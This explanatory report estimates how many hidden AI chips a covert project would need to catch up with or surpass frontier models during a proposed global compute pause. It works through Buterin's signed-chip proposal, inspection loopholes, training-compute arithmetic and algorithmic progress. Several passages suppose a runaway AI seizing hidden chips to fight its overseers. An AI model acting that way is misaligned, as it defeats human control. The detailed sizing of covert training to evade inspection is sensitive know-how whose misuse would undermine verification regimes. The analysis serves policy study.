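# How much clandestine compute would suffice to continue frontier AI training during a pause

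## What would a 90 percent compute cut do, and when would hidden chips defeat it?

A compute pause is a temporary, enforced, worldwide cut in the computing power available for artificial intelligence. The most capable AI models are built in data centers that hold very large numbers of specialised processors. Governments can count, inspect and unplug these processors, which they cannot do with ideas or software. If nine in ten of them were shut down for a year or two, nobody who obeyed the rules could keep building larger models at the present rate, but someone with enough processors hidden from the authorities might. How many would be enough depends on the purpose of the pause and on what counts as defeating it.

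The reasons for acting on computing power ("compute") are mostly physical and commercial. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, frontier models need it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large data centers are easier to spot than data or algorithms, chips can't be copied like files, and inspectors can measure compute. Few companies have enough of it to matter, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Hidden chips are harder to spot, but the other points still apply to them. Analysts can estimate their number only because they came from a handful of factories.

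### Buterin's pause button

The figure of 90 percent or more comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Since 2023 he has argued for what he calls d/acc, which means speeding up defensive technology, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving central authorities more power. AI safety critics replied that there might not be enough time for this. If human-level AI were three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) another three, someone would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, found this the most compelling objection he had met and described what he would support if it were right.

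His first choice was legal liability for the people who use, deploy or build AI systems. If that looked too weak, he would go further and create the ability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He was not proposing to make the cut in 2025, and he thought that having the ability would burden developers little until such a moment came. The extra time might be very valuable, since he believed a year of wartime effort can equal a hundred years of complacent work.

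The switch would be a trusted hardware component that manufacturers build into new industrial AI chips. The chips would run only while they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name a device, so the signatories could only keep all of these chips running or stop them all. Buterin liked this because a law that orders a shutdown invites exemptions, especially for militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. He excluded consumer chips and did not want to force harsh measures on unwilling small countries.

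Those omissions explain why he stopped at 90 to 99 percent. The remaining 1 to 10 percent allows for home computers, holdouts and anything inspectors miss. A pause could also work by licence, with a registry of chips and permission for 10 percent of the registered total (the permitted remainder) to keep running. An all-or-nothing signature could not do this. Hidden chips affect the two designs differently. If the target is a 99 percent cut in the whole world's compute, a hidden stock of 3 percent makes it unreachable, because the deepest possible cut is 97 percent. If the 99 percent is an order to registered owners, they can comply fully and the world will still have far more compute running than a 99 percent cut would leave.

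The component can only be built into new chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought that sophisticated on-chip checks would take a few years to develop and spread across enough of the world's compute. The expert estimates in its brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. A pause that began before then would have to rely on finding existing chips and turning them off, the approach that an incomplete list of chip owners would weaken most.

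Buterin argued that reducing compute ten to a hundredfold could easily decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins or loses a fast fight against the people trying to stop it. This reason for the size of the cut has little to do with covert laboratories. He acknowledged that the pause is a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. One critic, whose comment Coinlive reproduced, called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent.

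His later statements are harder to reconcile. In early November 2026, *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) summarized his position as being that trying to put a brake on AI is hopeless. Five days later, Buterin posted that a slowdown in the race to build giant data centers "seems quite net good" (Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). One can hold both views, since building fewer data centers is a much milder step than switching off existing ones. But one of his arguments for the slowdown also points to a problem with a pause. He reasoned that because algorithms keep improving, today's data centers will do within four years, probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. Anyone with hidden chips would benefit from the same improvements, so a pause that freezes hardware would limit what people can do with it only to the extent that it also slows research.

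### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models rely on. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Developers use these chips both to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process a huge amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A frontier training run uses many connected chips for months, while inference divides into separate requests that different machines can handle. A compute cut affects both uses, and a covert project would have to find chips for both, as well as for the experiments that come before a large run.

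A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Chips work faster but less precisely when they store each number in fewer binary digits (bits). An H100 chip can in theory do about 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

Since chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's stock of chips, uses the speed of 8-bit operations, while draft treaties to limit AI use the 16-bit speed, which is about 990 TFLOP/s for an H100. An H100 counts as one unit under either definition, but a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 counts for half as much in Epoch's unit as in the treaty drafts' unit.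 If a cap used one unit and an inventory used the other, their counts of the same chips could differ by a factor of two.

No training run gets the full theoretical speed. Chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Utilisation is the share of theoretical speed that a run actually obtains, and the total follows from a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × theoretical FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of running time

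A thousand H100s running for a year at 40 percent utilisation, with 16-bit numbers, give 1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7), or about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20 percent utilisation, the same total takes two thousand chips for a year or a thousand chips for two years. A one-to-two-year pause therefore limits a covert project by time as well as by number of chips. A project that needs three years on its hidden chips would not finish before a two-year pause ended.

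*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, covers only large-scale use, meaning the amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Below that threshold, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers intrusively, and measurement error would hide small violations. The paper suggests that the threshold could be far higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. A higher threshold would make inspection easier but leave more chips unmonitored.

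### Three sources of forbidden compute

Some chips would never enter the registry because their owners bought them before the pause, perhaps through smugglers, and did not declare them. Others would go missing after the pause starts, from a closed data center, a warehouse or a factory that is still producing. And some would stay where inspectors expect them, with permission to run, but do work that the permission does not cover.

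Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job in a similar way. Inspectors have to check that declared work is what its owner claims, that known data centers have no unexplained hours of use, and that nobody controls a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one cluster if one party controls them, which closes a loophole in the definition but may not close it in practice. A sensible cheat would target the weakest check, so the regime is about as strong as that check. They also caution that a covert project might combine small violations of different kinds to get enough compute, with no single source looking alarming.

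The UN Scientific Advisory Board singles out two routes, smuggling chips before they reach their secure enclosure and renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. Renting doesn't fit neatly into the three sources. If the host country takes part in the pause, renting is misuse of permitted machines. If the country stays outside, the machines may be visible, but no one has the authority to turn them off.

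A deeper cut leaves the stock of unregistered chips unchanged but reduces the compute that can be diverted from permitted machines. If a tenth of the permitted compute goes to forbidden work, that is about 1 percent of the world's pre-cut compute after a 90 percent cut and about 0.1 percent after a 99 percent cut.

Theft of idle chips could increase the hidden stock during a pause. If 3 percent of all chips are hidden, a 90 percent cut leaves about 87 percent of the world's chips intact but switched off, while their owners lose money on them. If one in thirty of those were stolen, the hidden stock would nearly double. A pause plan therefore needs to specify what happens to idle chips after they are switched off.

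### Four tests of defeat

Four different outcomes could each count as the defeat of a pause, and they do not need the same number of chips.

A covert project might catch up with the frozen frontier, the best models that existed when the pause began. For a pause starting in early December 2026, the frozen frontier would have included OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi called Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, but he mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 because he found that Astra had got worse in many practical ways. The frontier is a small group of models with different strengths, so "catching up" is a loose term. Catching up would defeat a pause meant to keep present abilities in few hands. It would do much less harm to a pause meant to stop new dangers from appearing, because some companies already have these abilities.

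Surpassing the frozen frontier is the more serious failure. Buterin wanted the pause to give people time to prepare if AI close to superintelligence starts to do things that risk catastrophe. If a hidden group builds a more dangerous model during the pause, that time is lost, even though those who complied gave up 90 percent of their computing power.

A covert project might also outrun everyone who complies. Buterin raised this as an objection to slowing technology in general, arguing that unless a society is totalitarian, whoever cheats most, in ways they can plausibly deny, gets ahead. He allowed that such restraint can work for a time, citing the success so far of nuclear non-proliferation. What a covert project needs to get ahead depends on what the rules let others do. If the rules forbid all frontier training, it has to surpass the frozen frontier. If others may train on the compute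 still permitted, it has to beat the largest lawful project, which depends on how much compute it has relative to that project.

Fear that a rival is cheating can end a pause even if no covert project exists. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because a state that holds back alone weakens its own industry and is still exposed to the hazards of other states' systems. They already see signs of this in the United States and China, where lawmakers and officials appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. Under this test, the relevant number is the largest hidden stock of chips that inspectors cannot rule out, even though the true stock could be zero, because a party that believes a rival has enough chips to surpass the frontier will act as if the rival does.

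How a pause comes about affects how much fear there is at the start. In 2025 Buterin rejected a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then in effect force China to sign limits on its machines. Buterin thought any limits should bind everyone equally. He objects on similar grounds to what he calls Plan C, which EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes as a plan for safety-minded laboratories to take a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. If several laboratories tried this at once, he said, each might see faster work at the others as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. A halt that starts with one side ahead also gives the other side its best reason to keep chips off the register.

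### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose 3 percent of the world's AI chips are hidden, roughly the share suggested by estimates of smuggling past export controls, and the authorities order a 90 percent cut for the rest. The registered chips would fall from 97 percent of the original total to 9.7 percent, while the hidden 3 percent kept running. Hidden chips would then make up about a quarter of the 12.7 percent still in use. With a 99 percent cut, the registered chips would fall to 0.97 percent, and hidden chips would make up about three quarters of the roughly 4 percent still in use.

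If *h* is the hidden share of compute before the pause and registered owners cut their compute by a fraction *c*, the share of the original total that still runs is *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*). The hidden share of the remaining compute is *h* divided by that sum.

| Hidden share before the pause | After a 90% cut | After a 95% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% runs; 9% of it hidden | 6.0% runs; 17% of it hidden | 2.0% runs; 50% of it hidden |
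| 3% | 12.7% runs; 24% of it hidden | 7.9% runs; 38% of it hidden | 4.0% runs; 76% of it hidden |
| 10% | 19.0% runs; 53% of it hidden | 14.5% runs; 69% of it hidden | 10.9% runs; 92% of it hidden |

If 3 percent of compute is hidden, a cut of about 97 percent leaves as much running legally as in secret, and with any deeper cut more runs in secret. After a 99 percent cut, even a 1 percent hidden stock is as large as all the compute that may legally run.

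Deeper cuts make a given hidden stock matter more for two of the tests. A hidden stock of 3 percent is less than a third of the permitted remainder after a 90 percent cut but about three times the permitted remainder after a 99 percent cut, so the deeper cut makes it much easier for the stock's holder to outrun the compliers. The compliers are also harder to reassure. If inspectors can say only "we believe we have found all but 3 percent", that offers fair comfort after a 90 percent cut and very little after a 99 percent cut. If a runaway AI could get hold of the hidden chips, they would also weaken the cut for the use Buterin had in mind, which was fighting such an AI. The tenfold reduction would become about eightfold, and the hundredfold one about twenty-five-fold.

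The shares overstate the danger in one respect, because they are calculated as if one organisation owned the whole hidden stock. If ten groups split it equally, each would have 0.3 percent of the old total. That is about a thirtieth of the compute permitted after a 90 percent cut, which would worry few people, but close to a third of what is permitted after a 99 percent cut. The permitted compute also has many owners, and much of it would be used to answer users' requests, so a single covert project might need less than half of all running compute to beat its largest lawful rival.

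None of this makes a shallower cut safer overall. Going from 90 to 99 percent gives a covert project no more compute, provided that the idle chips stay where they are, and it removes most of the permitted machines that somebody could misuse. Catching up and surpassing depend on absolute amounts of compute, which shares don't measure. If the world had one million H100-equivalents, a 3 percent hidden stock would be 30,000 of them; with ten million, it would be 300,000. At 40 percent utilisation, the larger stock could do about 3.7 × 10^27 16-bit FLOP in a year, and the smaller one a tenth of that. Whether either is enough depends on how much compute a frontier training run takes.

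## How many chips does one frontier training run need?

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the number of chips that a run needs:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (theoretical FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of running time)

At 35 percent utilisation, one H100 does about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year on 16-bit numbers.

The 35 percent figure is an assumption, but it can be checked against two older models whose developers published both the training compute and the chip-hours. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both released in 2024. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula predicts about 2.6 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million on a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. For Llama, it predicts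 about 30 million, and Meta reported about 31 million. The predictions are close enough to trust the method for well-run data centers, though both models are now far below the frontier.

### From GPT-5 to the models of 2026

The leading American developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. According to Rahman, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 (2023) and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5 (2025). A run of GPT-5's size needs only about 6,000 H100s for a year.

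Elon Musk's company xAI used far more. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts its Grok 3 at around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a common figure for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26, or about 46,000 H100s for a year. The Grok 4 figure may be somewhat high, because Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a training cost of around $500 million, which would buy 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP at rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. But a company that owns its chips may pay less than the rental price, so the two figures don't really conflict.

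There seems to be no published FLOP estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, but some of the inputs are known for GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's architecture but said it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave about the same number and said the chips were Grace Blackwell, a later generation than the H100. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took his number to mean server racks, which must be a mistake, since each rack holds 72 GPUs and 100,000 racks would come close to all the AI compute in the world.

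The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without citing a source. It also gives a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but this doesn't help confirm the duration, because it is the duration multiplied by the number of GPUs and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

If the duration is right, the run used roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP (for 90 days) to 9 × 10^26 FLOP (for 120 days). This assumes 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at 35 percent utilisation, each capable of about 2,500 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, two and a half times as many as an H100. Doing the same work in a year would take 62,000 to 83,000 H100s. The true figure could easily be higher. Aidan Clark, a research executive at OpenAI, tied the 100,000 GPUs to the first and longest phase of training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report by the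 Chinese business outlet 第一财经. Any later training would add to the total. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit numbers, the total could be up to twice as large.

Huang expects the next model to use 400,000 GPUs, which would provide about 3 × 10^27 FLOP over the same number of days. It is therefore reasonable to assume a target of 5 × 10^27 FLOP for a model one generation past the frontier of late 2026, and 5 × 10^28 FLOP for one well beyond that. Both are physically plausible, since Berg and Ho calculated that an American national project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes could manage a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

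### Shares of the world's chips

A pause would act on a world stock of about 20 million H100e. This estimate is inferred from a correction Epoch AI made in April 2026, when it removed about 1 million H100e from its count of the world's AI chips after finding a double-counting error, and described this as around 5 percent of the total. If nearly all of the stock were on the register, a 90 percent cut would leave a permitted remainder of about 2 million H100e.

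| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e for one year | Share of world stock | Share of permitted remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 300 | 0.0015% | 0.015% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3,500 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 46,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), rough | 7–9 × 10^26 | 62,000–83,000 | 0.3–0.4% | 3–4% |
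| Assumed target | 5 × 10^27 | 460,000 | 2.3% | 23% |
| Assumed target | 5 × 10^28 | 4.6 million | 23% | 230% |

The chip counts use 16-bit speed and 35 percent utilisation. Epoch AI's count uses 8-bit speed, but this makes no difference for chips that run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 does. Manufacturers have kept shipping chips since April, so the shares are more likely too high than too low.

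Training the existing models takes a small share of the world's chips. The run that produced GPT-5 would take 0.03 percent of them for a year, and even Astra's would take less than half a percent. A hidden stock of 3 percent, which is 600,000 H100e in a world of 20 million, would be enough in a year for about a hundred runs of GPT-5's size, or for one run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP with some chips to spare. In the same time it could complete only about an eighth of a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That run would take more than twice the entire permitted remainder, and no single company could have done it with the chips available at the end of 2025 unless it gave up nearly all its other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's compute at that point, or on average under 2 million H100e each.

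A training run would take up ten times as large a share of the permitted compute after a 99 percent cut as after a 90 percent cut. After the 99 percent cut, a run the size of Grok 4's would use nearly a quarter of all lawful compute for a year, so it would be hard to hide among permitted work.

Developers normally finish a run in a few months to keep up with competitors. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 167,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, 46,000 to finish in a year and 23,000 to finish in two. Short schedules are why published chip counts often look larger than the ones in the table. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the minimum for a run of 10^27 FLOP at 200,000 GPUs. By the formula, 200,000 H100s would finish that run in five and a half months, and about 92,000 would finish it in a year.

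### The best model need not be the largest run

The table ranks runs by size, which is not quite the same as ranking models by ability. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding and search, although OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The formula then gives 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly two to seven times the estimate for GPT-5.

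The reason is how developers divide compute between two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, increasingly through reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to post-train "reasoning" models that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

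Post-training was such a small share of the total that tripling it added little to the cost. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The saving is a rough average from limited data and varies by benchmark.

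OpenAI could presumably have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more good training tasks and above all more time, while Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and regarded this as a disaster. Other developers held back too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

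A covert project that aims only to catch up needs just the smallest run that reproduces the ability, which may be well below the largest run of the day. Better algorithms shrink that run further over time. But more capable models may again need larger runs, as Epoch AI expected. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute, after which tripling it would take nearly as many chips as tripling the whole run. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. That prediction seems to have held up, since 第一财经 describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training project so far.

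### Utilisation and number format

The number of chips needed depends heavily on utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 percent for pre-training by two Chinese companies, partly because their chips have slower memory and links than an H100. Berg and Ho used 40 percent, as did AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. For the 5 × 10^27 target, 40 percent utilisation lowers the requirement from 460,000 chips to 400,000, while 15 percent raises it to nearly 1.1 million. A covert project with mismatched or badly connected chips would probably be nearer the low end of this utilisation range.

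Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out long attempts before the training process can learn from them, and chips are much less efficient at generating text than at pre-training. Denain and Wu give 5 to 20 percent for this phase in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. It isn't clear which range they used, but both are far below 35 percent. If half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a run of Grok 4's size is reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, and the other half is pre-training at 35 percent, the run needs about 103,000 H100s for a year instead of 46,000. For a covert project, the shift towards post-training therefore reduces the FLOP needed for a given level of ability but increases the chip-hours needed per FLOP.

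The project would need fewer chips if it trained with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which is why Berg and Ho doubled their totals. With 8-bit training at 40 percent utilisation, the 5 × 10^27 target takes about 200,000 chips for a year, less than a fifth of the number needed for 16-bit training at 15 percent.

Developers don't necessarily get the full doubling in speed from 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit, and its reported chip-hours imply that the chips ran at about 33 percent of their 16-bit speed, or 17 percent of their 8-bit speed. Parts of the run still needed higher precision, and a chip that calculates faster spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. An estimate that uses 8-bit speed should therefore also assume lower utilisation. The 35 percent in the table is measured against 16-bit speed, so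 it already includes some of the benefit of 8-bit training.

### What one run leaves out

These counts are for a single training run that works the first time, done by developers who already know what to run. In practice, developers use most of their compute working that out. They test ideas on small models and then on larger ones, generate synthetic data (training text written by other models), do "derisking" runs to catch problems before the main run, and train models they never release.

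The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated from press reports about investor documents that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, separate from the $1.8 billion it spent on running models for users. The final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, accounted for about $500 million. The rest went to experiments, data and models that were abandoned or never released.

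Denain and Wu checked whether this was peculiar to one rich company. They looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of the models each company released, converted it into dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices, and compared the result with the company's research compute spending a quarter earlier.

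| Developer | Compute spending on R&D | Share on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $10 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $8 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $4 |

The whole effort thus cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs. The low end, which comes from MiniMax, is the least certain, because about 40 percent of the company's estimated training spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs make up 12.2 percent of MiniMax's spending, about the same share as at Z.ai, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

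The OpenAI figure is uncertain because it depends on how many years the cost of research compute was spread over. The investor documents showed $1 billion as one year's portion, and Epoch AI guessed two years, for a total of $2 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, the total would be $4 billion, and the ratio would rise from about ten to nearly fifteen.

Denain and Wu caution that their shares measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because chips sit idle between jobs or while someone looks for a bug, so the ratio is probably lower in FLOP. Spending is still the better measure for counting hidden chips, because a dollar of rented compute buys a certain number of chip-hours, busy or idle, and a covert project needs the idle hours too. The factor of four to ten should therefore multiply only the number of chips, not the FLOP target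 as well.

Public figures for 2026 are limited. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The split between research, training and serving users isn't public. If even a third went to research and development, that would be about seventeen times the higher of Infobae's two cost figures for Astra. This ratio can't be used as a multiplier, because the budget also pays for other models and the cost figure may leave out post-training. Still, it doesn't suggest that final runs have started to take up most of the research compute.

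AI 2027 projected that a leading company would put about 35 percent of its compute into experiments, 20 percent into synthetic data and 20 percent into training runs. Excluding the 20 percent for outside customers, the company's total compute would be four times the amount used for training runs, which is at the bottom of the range from the three companies.

A covert project might not need the full factor. OpenAI's research budget covered several product lines and basic research not tied to a particular model, and a project with one goal could skip much of that. A developer behind the frontier can also read published papers, train on the answers of better models, or concentrate on what it knows to be possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that such developers should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million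 exchanges from Claude for training. Z.ai does not fit, and Denain and Wu thought three companies were too few to settle the matter. A factor near four seems reasonable for catching up with the frozen frontier, and one nearer ten for surpassing it, because nobody has yet shown what works beyond it. A project that already has a finished model's weights could need less.

| Size of final run | Whole project, one year (H100e) | Whole project, two years (H100e) |
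|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24,000–60,000 | 12,000–30,000 |
| Grok 4 | 180,000–460,000 | 90,000–230,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rough | 250,000–830,000 | 125,000–415,000 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.8–4.6 million | 0.9–2.3 million |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 18–46 million | 9–23 million |

By this measure, the 600,000 hidden chips would cover a project of GPT-5's size many times over and one of Astra's size within two years. The 5 × 10^27 target seemed feasible as a single run, but a full project would need 1.5 to 4 times as many chips even over two years, before any savings from better algorithms. The largest target would need about as many chips as exist in the world, or more.

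Extra chips can also only partly shorten the time experiments take, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Berg and Ho suspect that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer, and required much more human effort, than OpenAI expected. The same hidden chips can do the experiments first and then the final run. In a one-year project, the final run would use all the chips for the last three months with a factor of four, or for the last five weeks or slightly more with a factor of ten, provided that all the chips can work on one model at once.

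## How far do better algorithms shrink the hardware needed?

A training run that would take 460,000 H100s a year today may need far fewer chips in a year or two, because developers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If efficiency triples in a year, the 5 × 10^27 FLOP target shrinks to about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which 153,000 H100s can complete in a year. If it grows tenfold, 46,000 are enough. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6× to 60×. Over two years, the lowest estimate would divide the compute requirement by about two and a half and the highest by 3,600.

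"Algorithms" here include the design of the model, the training procedure and the choice of training text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" because he suspects that most of the gain comes from better data. He pictures progress as a curve of ability against training compute. Better methods shift the curve to the left, so the same ability takes less compute. If the curve shifts by the same factor everywhere, one yearly rate describes the change. If it also gets steeper, large runs gain more than small ones, and a rate measured at one scale doesn't hold at another. What would happen in a pause depends a good deal on which is true.

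### Estimates from models already trained

Most estimates start from a list of past models, with their training compute, release dates and some measure of ability. The best known, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), fitted scaling laws to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on. The paper added terms that let the error fall over time to represent better methods.

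"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year that is usually rounded to 3×. Across the ten best versions of the paper's formula, the median halving time was 7.8 months, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. A later review by Ho, using updated data, gives a range of 1.5× to 64× a year.

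The formula assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The study also covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models, so it is a better guide to past progress than to current progress.

A newer approach measures ability with benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, such that a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal. They then related ability to training compute:

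ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

*k* is how much ability a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* ÷ *k*).

To separate *k* from *b*, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families qualified, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives about 6× a year. LLaMA gives 5×, LLaMA 2 gives 4× and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Including the statistical error in each family widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, their central estimate would be between 4× and 5×.

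The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher used a series of score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The median decline across thresholds was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted more was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. After considering other studies, he estimated 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

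One comparison suggests that the high figures are at least partly real. Two models from the Chinese Qwen series came out about seven and a half months apart, and the later one beat the earlier one with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the later model is a reasoning model that produces much longer answers, so it needs more compute to run even though it took less to train. Scher compared reasoning models at their highest effort, which makes recent models appear to need less total compute than they do.

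Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the method is unreliable. The rates for individual thresholds range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. Shah thought two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah conceded that point but still preferred the median, and he expected newer models to look better partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks. Despite disagreeing about the method, they made fairly similar forecasts of how much less compute it would take by September 2026 to match a particular DeepSeek model from September 2025. Scher expected a twentyfold reduction and Shah a nearly thirteenfold one.

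### Retraining old and new methods side by side

Unlike lists of past models, an experiment can show how an old design would have performed if somebody had trained it with more compute. The researcher trains the old and new versions under the same conditions and measures how much compute each needs to reach the same result.

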